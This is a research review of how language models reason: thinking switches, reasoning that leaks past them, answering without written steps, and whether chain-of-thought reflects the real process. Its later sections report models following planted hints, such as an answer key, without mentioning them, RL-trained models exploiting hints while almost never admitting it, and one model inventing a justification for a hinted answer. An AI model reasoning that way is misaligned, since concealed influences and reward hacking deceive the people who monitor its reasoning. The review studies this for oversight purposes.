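### Does a habit learned on mathematics carry over?

To test whether training in one subject changes responses in others, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained three versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone, using the same problems for each. One version used GRPO with a reward for correct answers. The other two used supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, written with its thinking mode on for one version and off for the other.

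| Test | Base model | Fine-tuned, thinking | Fine-tuned, no thinking | Reinforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
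| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement on mathematics raised the model's scores on all the other tests in the table, though instruction following barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning helped with science and planning, but made the model worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference among more than 20 published reasoning models. Those trained by reinforcement consistently transferred better to other tasks. These models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is stronger evidence.

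Some of these changes are too large to be changes in ability. HaluEval largely asks for yes-or-no judgements, so guessing should score about 50%. A score of 2.3% suggests that the fine-tuned model had stopped giving answers in a form the grader could read. The base model's 10.7% on planning looks like the same kind of problem, but here all three kinds of training fixed it. The table may therefore reflect how the models format their answers as much as how well they reason.

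Long reasoning itself probably didn't cause the drop in instruction following, because the version trained on solutions without thinking got worse at it by just as much. Copying another model's solutions to a single kind of problem seems to have been enough to cause the drop. Reinforcement avoids much of this by training the model on its own responses. The loss also appears repairable, since DeepSeek's R1, which was trained on a wider range of requests, followed instructions far better than R1-Zero.

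Huan and colleagues did not count steps, so their scores don't show whether the habit of writing them spread to other subjects, but their comparison of next-token probabilities gives a hint. Supervised fine-tuning moved the model's probabilities further from the base model's than reinforcement did, both on mathematics and on tasks outside reasoning. On maths problems, reinforcement mainly changed connecting words such as "But" and "So", while fine-tuning also changed many words with no obvious role in the argument. Supervised fine-tuning therefore seems to have carried more of its style into other subjects than reinforcement did, although it brought less benefit there.

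There is also some reason to think that what spread under reinforcement was partly a default way of responding. Wang and colleagues had raised the same base model's MATH500 score to 86.6% using only a fixed opening, close to the 87.8% that reinforcement reached here. If reinforcement mainly made the model start its responses better, the gains in science and programming could also have come from better openings. Giving the base model the same fixed opening on the science and programming questions would be an easy way to test this.

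Bhaskar and colleagues tested a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on chat and creative writing, and found that better results on reasoning tasks don't guarantee better conversation.

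## Behavioural tests that tell the model to answer directly

The 2023 reflection tests did not tell models how to respond, so they measured how common a default was but not how strong it was. To measure strength, researchers tell the model to answer directly and see whether it reasons explicitly anyway. Kim and colleagues found the reverse in Flan-T5, which often answered directly even when asked to think step by step.

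Researchers can give this instruction by closing the model's separate reasoning passage with a thinking switch, or by forbidding reasoning in the prompt.

### How developers train a thinking switch

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team built a switch that turns thinking on or off. The team first trained its two flagship models to reason at length, through a short supervised stage and then GRPO on 3,995 problems. It then added the switch by supervised fine-tuning on a mix of examples. If a request had a flag turning thinking on, the example response included a full reasoning passage before the reply, and if the flag turned thinking off, that passage was empty. The team also included full passages after requests with no flag, which made thinking the default.

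In longer conversations, the team put several flags in the user's messages and had the response follow the last one. Later reinforcement learning rewarded the models for obeying the flags, among many other things. The smaller Qwen3 models learned the switch by distillation from the flagship models running in both modes.

Developers can also turn thinking off with a software setting. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the setting places an empty reasoning passage at the start of the response, and the model continues from there. This is a form of prefilling, with the empty passage as the opening cue.

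This recipe doesn't require the model to leave steps out of its replies. The no-thinking examples include mathematics and programming, where good replies often include the working. Qwen3-235B scored 40.1% on AIME 2024 with thinking off, compared with 85.7% with thinking on, and it is unlikely to have reached 40% by giving only final answers.

### Reasoning that leaks past the switch

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3-8B with thinking off to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode. On MATH500, Qwen3's responses were longer (958 tokens against 703) and used words such as "wait" and "hmm" 646 times in total, while the older model's contained none. A judge model also found visible reasoning in 92% to 100% of the responses that three Qwen3 models gave with thinking off on three benchmarks.

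That last result is less serious than it sounds, because the prompt in the paper's own example asks for step-by-step reasoning, so a worked solution follows the instruction. Words like "wait" are better evidence of leakage because they belong to the long reasoning style. Qwen3-8B wrote about 130 times as many of them with thinking on as with it off, so the switch worked fairly well by that measure.

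With other switches, much more reasoning leaks into the no-thinking mode. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained three versions of the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 80,000 examples each. The first used only thinking examples, the second only no-thinking examples and the third a mix. With thinking off, the mixed version averaged 2,971 tokens on MATH500, compared with 430 for the version trained only on no-thinking examples. It also wrote 61% as many reflection words as it did with thinking on. Yet on the much harder AIME problems, it averaged only 854 tokens and wrote a single reflection word in the whole test. If the model kept reasoning because the problems required it, one would expect more leakage on the harder problems.

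Four changes to training reduced the leak: using more examples, using a larger share of no-thinking examples, using different questions for the two modes, and training on thinking examples alone before adding the others. A recipe based on these findings cut the average no-thinking response on MATH500 from 1,085 tokens to 585, and the number of reflection words from 5,917 to 522. It did so without a meaningful loss of accuracy, so much of the leaked text had done little to improve the answers.

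*Path-Lock Expert* (2026) attributes leakage to a design in which one set of weights must produce two competing kinds of response. Separating the modes inside the network made no-thinking responses shorter, with less leakage and better accuracy in the main tests.

#### Reinforcement can weaken the switch

In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO, keeping thinking off throughout. On 90 AIME problems, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. Its average response grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and reflection words per response rose from 1.3 to 13. Before GRPO training, the same model scored 74% with thinking on.

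The researchers then multiplied the weight change from training to exaggerate its effect. At three times the change, about half of the responses contained the marker that closes a reasoning passage, although no passage was open. The marker typically appeared about 91% of the way through a response, almost exactly where it falls with thinking on. The original model had never written it in 1,260 no-thinking responses. Accuracy rose as high as 72% but never passed the original model's 74%.

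To test whether the gain depended on this drift, Zhu and colleagues found eight directions in each layer's activations that separate the two modes. They replaced the trained model's values along these directions with the original model's, which removed 75% of the gain. Doing the same along the eight directions in which activations vary most removed 22%. These percentages are rough because the gain was only 22 points on 180 responses.

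A few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, account for much of the switch. In the original model, the researchers blocked attention to the empty passage in the 5% of heads that used it most. This cut the KL divergence from thinking mode by 72%, compared with 3% for randomly chosen heads. The heads that carried most of the effect of reinforcement were also in that 5%.

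The reward depended only on the final answer. But among responses to the same question, correct ones resembled thinking-mode text slightly more than wrong ones did. By the Price equation, this difference is enough to make the style become more common.

Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, estimated how much of such gains depends on the drift toward thinking mode. They found the direction in which the original model's average activations differ between modes, then moved each trained model back along it by as much as training had moved it. If accuracy is Y₀ before training, Y₁ after training and Y₂ after this reversal, the share that depends on the drift is

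λ = (Y₁ − Y₂) / (Y₁ − Y₀)

For example, if training raises accuracy from 20% to 40% and the reversal lowers it to 30%, the reversal has removed half the gain. Across nine trained versions of three models, this share ranged from 42% to 79%. In two other cases, training had moved the model away from thinking mode and lowered its accuracy. Reversing that movement raised accuracy, so general damage from the intervention is unlikely to explain the drops in the other nine. The gain that remains after the reversal could be new skill, or leakage along directions the method doesn't cover.

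### Training a model to choose when to reason

Developers have also tried to train models to choose for themselves when to reason at length. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) surveys methods such as AdaptThink, AdaCoT, AutoThink and ARM. These use fine-tuning, preference training or reinforcement, and aim for long reasoning on hard questions and short responses on easy ones.

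The two-strategy model shows how reinforcement could do this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and the developer subtracts a small penalty c whenever the model starts a reasoning passage. Reasoning then increases the expected reward only if a − b > c, where a and b are the model's accuracy with and without it. Thinking added 2.6 points to Qwen3-235B's accuracy on first-grade maths and 16.7 on GSM8K. A penalty of 0.05, equivalent to 5 points, would therefore favour skipping the passage on first-grade maths and keeping it on GSM8K. This example omits most details of the published methods.

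One measure of success is the chain-of-thought trigger rate, the share of requests for which the model starts a long reasoning passage. AdaCoT's developers used it to show savings on real user traffic. However, a model could lower its trigger rate by moving the same reasoning into the reply, and a penalty that applies only to the passage would reward this. Liu and Honavar cite a 2026 paper by Gan and colleagues as earlier evidence of behaviour related to leakage. That paper is about reward hacking (earning reward in an unintended way) in models with a switch.

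Zhu and Li also cite studies in which models trained by reinforcement often kept reasoning when told to answer directly, while models trained by supervised fine-tuning complied. This could mean that reinforcement makes reasoning a firmer default, although the survey's main example of a reinforced model, QwQ-32B, went through both kinds of training.

### Six levels of control

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested direct answering under six levels of control.

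| Level | Thinking switch | What the researchers added |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | On | Nothing |
| Switch off | Off | Nothing |
| Steps requested | Off | "Think step by step." |
| Soft instruction | Off | "A very short lead-in is allowed, but do not explain." |
| Strict instruction | Off | "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." |
| Forced opening | Off | A prefilled "The answer is", followed by the start of an answer box |

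The models were Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash. Thinking in Gemini-3-Flash can be set to minimal but not turned off completely. The yes/no questions came from BoolQ and StrategyQA, the multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and the open-answer maths problems from GSM8K and MATH.

Lei and colleagues measured responses in three ways. The answer-only rate is the share of responses with a readable final answer and no other substantive text. A relevance score compares the meaning of the question with that of any text before the answer. For the rate of visible inference, they gave GPT-5.5 the question and the text before the answer, and used it to classify whether the text contained at least one step of reasoning, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. Restating the question or using a phrase such as "The correct answer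 is" didn't count.

Five people labelled a sample of 600 responses and agreed with GPT-5.5 about visible inference 98.8% of the time on average. The table gives the rates of visible inference for all six models together.

| Question type | Switch off (%) | Strict instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| Multiple choice | 45.6 | 5.4 |
| Open answer | 99.7 | 62.0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same responses separately and gave similar figures, including 61.0% for open answers under the strict instruction. The relevance score rose in the same order, from yes/no to multiple-choice to open questions.

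Without a reasoning passage, models answered yes/no questions directly by default, but this default was easy to change. When the prompt asked Qwen3-4B to think step by step, its answer-only rate on BoolQ fell from 98.1% to 2.3%. GPT-5.4 was the main exception and mostly kept answering directly on yes/no and multiple-choice questions. On open questions, models wrote steps by default, and this default was much harder to change.

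### What the average hides

Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B produced 76% of the responses, so the pooled rates mostly reflect those two models. Individual models behaved very differently on open questions. The table shows how often each model followed the strict instruction and how much its accuracy changed compared with turning the switch off alone.

| Model | GSM8K, answer only (%) | GSM8K, change in accuracy (points) | MATH, answer only (%) | MATH, change in accuracy (points) |
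|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | +0.1 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2 | −49.0 | 26.8 | −6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5 | +0.9 | 1.2 | −1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8 | −25.1 | 60.9 | −16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | −22.7 | 99.8 | −28.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.0 | +11.0 | 0.0 | +12.6 |

With Gemini excluded, accuracy on open questions fell by about 15 points on average, but no individual model's typical loss was close to that. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B nearly always wrote out steps despite the instruction and kept their accuracy, while GPT-5.4 almost always answered directly and lost 23 to 29 points.

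Gemini's results are harder to interpret. Its thinking was never fully off, and responses with any sign of hidden reasoning did not count as answer-only. About 13% of its responses across the first five levels also lacked a final answer in the required box, so its higher scores under the strict instruction may partly reflect better formatting.

The soft instruction could lower accuracy as much as the strict one. It cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy on GSM8K from 93.4% to 51.8%. On MATH, the model scored 36.9% under the soft instruction and 66.1% under the strict one, which it often did not follow there.

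### The same question in three forms

Yes/no questions and maths problems differ in subject and difficulty as well as in the form of the answer. To separate these effects, Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers from MMLU and MMLU-Pro as yes/no and open questions. One question asks for the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of 5√5. The multiple-choice form offers four areas, the yes/no form asks whether 50 is correct, and the open form gives no candidates. The table shows Qwen3-32B's results.

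| Form | Accuracy, switch off (%) | Answer only, switch off (%) | Visible inference, switch off (%) | Accuracy, strict instruction (%) | Answer only, strict instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 78.9 | 62.5 | 36.9 | 69.6 | 100.0 |
| Multiple choice | 77.8 | 10.5 | 87.0 | 52.9 | 94.1 |
| Open | 52.6 | 0.0 | 90.1 | 40.4 | 82.7 |

Checking that the area is 50 takes much the same calculation as finding it, yet the model showed its working far less often on yes/no questions. The form of the question therefore seems to act as a cue, much as the opening of a response does. But yes/no questions also require steps less. A guess is right half the time, and the strict instruction lowered accuracy by only 9 points, compared with 25 on multiple choice.

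Smaller changes to the format had less effect. With the switch off, shuffling the MMLU options or labelling them with numbers changed the answer-only rates of the two smaller Qwen models by at most 8 points.

### Forcing the answer to come first

The strongest control, short of training that removes the steps, is to start the answer for the model. Lei and colleagues did this with the three Qwen models and DeepSeek, and graded only the first answer in the box, even if the model corrected itself later. Compared with turning the switch off, starting the answer lowered average accuracy from 83.9% to 74.7% on yes/no questions, from 77.7% to 59.9% on multiple choice, and from 83.8% to 32.8% on open questions.

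Some of this loss comes from the format, since about a third of DeepSeek's first boxes were empty, unclosed or otherwise unusable. The forced-opening test also used smaller samples, different token limits for two models and a different version of DeepSeek. But these problems can't explain the sharp drop on open questions, because the three Qwen models had almost no unusable boxes and still averaged only 31%.

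The forced opening didn't always stop models from reasoning. Qwen3-4B wrote visible steps after its first answer on 98.9% of open questions, too late to affect the graded answer. In one response, Qwen3-235B put the calculation inside the box, writing 170 + 23 − 20 − 13 = 160. The measure counts this response as answer-only, so it misses some reasoning.

The words had this effect only at the start of the response. When the researchers put them at the end of the user's message, Qwen3-4B scored 91.0% on GSM8K and always wrote more than the answer, much as it had with the switch off.

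### Habit or need?

Lei and colleagues use "thinking inertia" to mean visible inference that persists under no-thinking controls. But when the only control is switching thinking off, the prompt doesn't forbid reasoning steps, so the 99.7% on open questions mostly shows what these models do by default when they have no separate passage to reason in. The 62% under the strict instruction is better evidence that the behaviour persists.

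Even then, a model may keep reasoning because it can't otherwise find the answer. Qwen3-4B kept reasoning despite the strict instruction on nearly every open question, and it got only 18.6% of them right when it had to answer first. But a model that needs the steps may still leave them out, as GPT-5.4 did, losing accuracy. This difference may come from how strongly each model's training favoured following instructions over getting the answer right.

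Results on individual MMLU subjects show that a model may write out steps it doesn't need or skip steps that would help. With thinking switched off, Qwen3-4B added text to its answer on 88% of professional law questions. Under the strict instruction, it added none and its accuracy barely changed (46.9% to 46.2%), so the extra text was easy to suppress and made little difference to accuracy. On elementary mathematics, the model added text to every answer with thinking off and to about a third under the strict instruction, and its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 81.0%. On moral scenarios, Qwen3-32B gave only an answer every time with thinking off and scored 58.8%, compared with 73.0% with thinking on.

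Qwen3-235B gives the best evidence that writing out steps is a firm habit. With the forced opening, it got 40.7% of open questions right on its first answer, usually with no text outside the box. Under the strict instruction, it gave an answer without steps only about 1% of the time. It therefore seems to have written steps for many questions it could have answered without them. However, some calculations inside the box may inflate the 40.7% figure, and the two tests ran the model in different ways. The model may also be unable to tell reliably in advance which questions it can answer directly.

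In a cleaner test, the researchers would first find questions that a model repeatedly gets right when it must answer immediately, counting any calculation in the box as a step. They could then give the strict instruction on only those questions. If the model still wrote out steps, it would be hard to argue that it needed them to answer correctly.

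## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

Explicit reasoning could become automatic for a model in two senses. The model might write out the steps every time, as Qwen3-235B does on open maths questions even when told not to. Or it might learn the method well enough to answer without writing any steps, as an adult adds 7 and 8 without counting. A model could do either without the other, and the evidence so far has mostly concerned the first.

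### Training the steps away

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, set out to produce the silent skill deliberately. They trained a model to write full working, then deleted the working from the training examples a few tokens at a time, starting from the left, and kept training. For 12 × 34 the working is 48 + 360, which makes six tokens if each digit and the plus sign count separately. After six deletions, only the question and the answer remain. When s of the m tokens of working have gone, the loss is

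L = −log p(steps s+1 to m, answer | prompt)

Once s reaches m, this is the ordinary loss for training on direct answers, so the model ends up with the same objective as one that never saw any steps. The table compares these two models and a third that writes out its steps. The multiplication results are for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 12 layers.

| Task | Never saw steps (%) | Steps trained away (%) | Writes steps (%) |
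|---|---|---|---|
| 4-digit × 4-digit | 29 | 100 | 100 |
| 5-digit × 5-digit | 1 | 95 | 100 |
| 9-digit × 9-digit | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| GSM8K, GPT-2 Small | 13 | 30 | 41 |
| GSM8K, Phi-3 3.8B | 28 | 31 | 74 |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B | 38 | 51 | 68 |

The working for a nine-digit multiplication takes 246 tokens, but a very small network learned to multiply without writing any of them. So weights that can do this multiplication without written steps exist, but training on answers alone didn't produce them. Similarly, a small transformer could compute the answer to Tsilivis and colleagues' parity task directly but struggled to learn how.

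Multiplication may be unusually well suited to removing the written steps. The model writes the product one digit at a time, lowest digit first, so each digit can build on the ones before it, and writing the answer provides some of the serial computation that the steps would have provided. A GSM8K answer is typically two tokens long, which may partly explain why, with the steps removed, Mistral scored 17 points lower there and Phi-3 did barely better than if it had never been trained on any.

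The method was also fragile. GPT-2 Small couldn't do 11-digit multiplication with all of the written steps removed, though a version with only some removed was right more than 70% of the time at four times the speed. Training failed when Deng and colleagues deleted 16 tokens per pass through the data instead of 8, and deleting from the right instead of the left worked much worse. Of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random seed, one learned the task and the other failed once the steps were gone.

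A second method from 2024 works without a gradual schedule. The model answers a large set of questions with the help of extra reasoning, then researchers discard the reasoning and fine-tune the same model on the final answers. They keep only answers that the model reaches consistently, for example by majority vote over eight attempts, without using an answer key.

On the last-letter task, Llama-2-70B-Chat scored 30.0% when it responded normally and 44.5% when it first rewrote the question in more detail. After training on the answers from the longer procedure, it scored 98.0% without rewriting the question. Training on the model's own ordinary answers, filtered the same way, raised the score to 69.5%. More than half of the gain therefore didn't need the extra reasoning, and the model may largely have learned what the task was rather than absorbed that reasoning.

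The method also worked for tracking coin flips, ignoring a biased opinion in the prompt and judging which of two responses is better. It did poorly on GSM8K, where only 57% of the model's majority answers were right to begin with. Multi-step arithmetic, where written steps help most, was thus the hard case for both methods.

Some later methods keep the intermediate steps but don't write them out in words. In methods such as Coconut, the model feeds a hidden state back in as its next input instead of a token. *SIM-CoT* (2025) describes Coconut as learning only from the final answer, and CODI, a related method, as learning from a whole reasoning trace. *SIM-CoT* adds a training signal for each hidden step, which makes training more stable. These models still take extra passes before answering, but nobody can read what happens in them.

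### What current models can do without steps

ChatGPT, which had none of this special training, solved most of the reflection puzzles when Hagendorff and colleagues made it answer immediately. More recent tests use problems that a model is less likely to have seen.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, gave eleven models five kinds of small puzzle, with and without written steps. In one kind, the model starts from 3, multiplies by 83, adds 15 and takes the remainder after dividing by 97, then repeats this twice with the result. This gives 70, 5 and 42, and the answer is the remainder when 42 is divided by 4, which is 2. With written steps, nearly every model solved nearly every puzzle, so the models differed almost entirely in how well they did without them.

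Those differences were large. Most of the models could solve short elimination puzzles without written steps, but OLMo-3-32B's accuracy fell from 83% with one constraint to 28% with two and 4% with three. When the models multiplied three- to five-digit numbers, writing out steps raised accuracy by at most 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 44 to 56 points for GPT-5.5.

The models only had to give the product's remainder after division by 4, which makes the multiplication result less impressive. A model that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time. The remainder also depends only on the last two digits of each number. For 42,098 × 4,657, the remainders of 98 and 57 are 2 and 1, so the answer is 2. Opus 4.8 may use this shortcut more reliably than the other models. Accuracy without written steps fell for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-122B as the numbers got longer, which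 suggests that those two don't rely on the shortcut.

#### Chaining facts

Researchers have studied silent reasoning most closely with two-hop questions, which require one fact to look up another. One such question is "Which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. But a model may answer such a question correctly without combining the two facts if the person and the answer often appear together in its training text. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, therefore leaves out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

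In January 2026, Redwood Research's *recent llms can do 2 hop and 3 hop* reported results on new questions about real facts, with no written steps allowed. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and the newer Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4. These figures are roughly what one would expect if every link between facts had the same chance of failing. A two-hop question has one such link and a three-hop question has two, so 60% accuracy on two-hop questions predicts 36% on three-hop questions, and 31% predicts about 10%. If that pattern holds, accuracy without written steps falls quickly toward zero as hops are added, even for a model that does well on short chains. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

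Other results show how much this depends on where the facts come from. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned on invented facts, couldn't combine two of them but could sometimes combine one with a real fact. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) presents evidence that Gemma-2-27B, given 20 examples in the prompt, works out the linking concept internally before it produces the answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which a model retrieved the linking fact but its later layers often failed to use it.

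In ordinary pretraining, models seem to learn only slowly to solve problems without writing out the steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests this with a prompt that gives three people's birth years, says that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asks for the birth year of one of those others. The problem takes two trivial steps when written out, but without them, no model with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three years.

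Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested whether a different architecture would help. A standard transformer correctly answered almost none of the two-hop questions whose linking fact had never appeared in a two-hop training example. They then built models that run their layers twice and internally pass the linking entity to the second run as a token, much as a written step does. Two of the three versions were almost perfect when trained only on the answers, but accuracy rose and then declined when training covered every token, as it does for language models.

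#### Does training on written reasoning improve direct answers?

None of these studies isolates the effect of training on millions of worked solutions on a model's ability to answer without written steps. An improvement is plausible, but the recent models that do well without steps differ from the others in size, pretraining data and much else, so their scores can't show what the worked solutions contributed.

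Deng and colleagues come closest to showing that learning to write out steps also improves a model's answers when it doesn't write them, because their comparison models never saw steps and did far worse. But they deliberately trained the steps away, on one narrow task at a time. Their result shows that a model can learn to answer without written steps by first training with them, but not that a model that keeps writing its steps also gains this ability.

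Two earlier results differ on whether training with written reasoning improves direct answers. Models gave better direct answers when Longpre and colleagues' instruction mix included written reasoning, but those datasets also added questions, so the written steps may not have caused the improvement. Wu and colleagues' thinking models got worse at giving only the answer on GSM8K, even compared with the version trained without private thoughts.

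A proper test would be easy to run. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same problems, one with the steps and one with only the answers, and then have both answer new problems without writing out steps first.

### Are the steps a matter of form?

A model may settle on an answer early and then write out steps because its training rewarded responses that include them. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. The most direct test of faithfulness is to corrupt the written steps and see whether the answer changes.

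In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether Claude models' answers depended on their written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises their results as showing that this dependence varied substantially from task to task, so no single answer applies to a model as a whole. When an inserted mistake doesn't change the answer, the model may have ignored the steps, or it may have used them and corrected the mistake.

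Results from probes are also mixed. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a finding by Boppana and colleagues that models often commit to an answer early and then keep writing, a pattern the researchers call reasoning theater. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that further tokens matter little after 70% to 85% of the reasoning. By contrast, *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that in maths and logic, a probe can read the final answer only near the end of the reasoning. These findings are compatible if models need the steps for calculation but not for questions they can answer from memory, and if they keep checking after they have finished calculating. Performance on open maths questions also fell sharply when Lei and colleagues made models answer first, which suggests that models use the steps to reach those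 answers.

### Does the reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Another test plants a hint in the prompt. Researchers record a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint, such as a professor's opinion or a tag that looks like an answer key, that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and an accurate account of the reasoning should mention the hint.

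In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In a further experiment, models that had learned through reinforcement to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights and 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. The rate was 79.4% when the hint was a stolen answer key but only 35.5% when it was the model's own supposed earlier answer.

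DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Chen and colleagues' test. Young used more explicit hints and a broader judging standard, and may have tested a later version of the model. Classifying the same responses in a different way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Rates like these are useful for comparing models within one study, but I would not read any of them as the share of reasoning that is honest.

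The companion study looked separately at the reasoning passage and the visible reply. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed the hint, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the reply, and the reverse happened in only 0.5%. In one case, Step-3.5-Flash's reasoning on an anatomy question reached the correct option, A, then noted that the answer key gave C and switched to C. Its reply was that letter alone. The prompt had asked for exactly one answer, so a one-letter reply isn't necessarily concealment. That instruction doesn't account for a few other replies, such as one in which DeepSeek-R1 supported the hinted option with a made-up medical explanation that appeared nowhere in its reasoning.

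### Why leaving out the hint doesn't make the steps idle

Failing to mention an influence is a different fault from writing steps that don't affect the answer. Suppose a professor's opinion leads a model to write more arguments for C, and those arguments lead it to choose C. The reasoning never mentions the professor, but without the written arguments the model might not have chosen C.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested for this by taking reasoning that did not mention a hint and replacing all of it with three dots. In many settings the answer changed more than 20% of the time, and for one small Llama model with one kind of hint, it changed 60% of the time. They also made models unlearn individual steps, which changed the same Llama model's direct answer in at least half of the cases they could test.

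They then split a hint's effect in two by mixing old and new reasoning. If p is the probability of the hinted answer,

direct effect = p(hint, old reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

The new reasoning is what the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose p is 10% with neither, 30% with only the hint and 45% with only the new reasoning. The direct effect is then 20 points and the indirect effect 35, so the hint influences the answer more through the written text than directly. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect above zero for every small model and task they tried, even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor.

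This is good evidence that the text affects the answer, but weaker evidence that it contains reasoning. Some of the texts state an answer before the final response, and a model that has written "so the answer is C" will tend to answer C even if the earlier steps contributed nothing. A stricter test would delete any sentence that names an option.

They also sampled many responses per question to see whether any would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned it reached almost 90% for a small Gemma model but stayed below 50% for the two small Llama models. When the hint was a hidden tag or a marked option, extra samples barely raised that chance. Some omissions therefore look like incomplete reporting, while others look systematic. The judge model that decided whether a response mentioned the hint was often wrong, but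 the dots and unlearning results held up when the analysis used only reasoning that never contained the hint's words.

#### Hints that take work to use

A model can follow a simple hint without mentioning it because there is nothing to compute. In 2025, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that a model has to write out the computation to use a hint that takes several steps to decode. Dhoot and colleagues tested this on their eleven models, using questions that each model could usually answer correctly. The simple hints stated the wrong option outright, while the complex ones gave it as a sum in which letters stood for numbers.

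GPT-5.5 followed simple hints without mentioning them 38 percentage points more often than expected by chance, compared with 5 points for complex hints. Most of the other models also fell close to zero with complex hints, though some, such as GPT-OSS-120B, were already near zero with simple ones. Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but almost always wrote out the decoding. These results don't show whether models were unable to decode the hints silently or became less willing to follow them after writing them out.

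More surprisingly, models usually wrote out the decoding even for hints they could decode without writing out the steps. Across all pairs of model and puzzle type, models followed a hint without mentioning it at most 30% of the time. Dhoot and colleagues guess that later training has entrenched the habit of writing things down. If so, the habit helps anyone who monitors these models, but further training could remove it.

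They tested the public checkpoints of OLMo-3-32B, using only simple hints, to find the source of this behaviour. The table shows how much more often than chance each checkpoint chose the hinted option. It also shows how often a checkpoint that followed the hint did not mention it, corrected for chance.

| Training stage | Excess following, no steps (points) | Excess following, with steps (points) | Hint not mentioned (%) |
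|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30 | 19 | 43 |
| Preference training | 9 | 11 | 57 |
| Reinforcement with checkable answers | 19 | 7 | 51 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the model often derived the right answer, noticed that the hint disagreed and openly switched to the hinted answer. After preference training, it followed the hint less often, but when it did, it tended to justify the hinted answer as its own conclusion. At that stage, writing steps no longer reduced the hint's influence. After reinforcement, the steps cut that influence by more than half, so they were clearly affecting the answer, even though the model still failed to mention the hint about as often as before. The table omits the base model because its behaviour was too erratic to interpret. It sometimes wrote its reasoning after giving the answer, too late to affect it.
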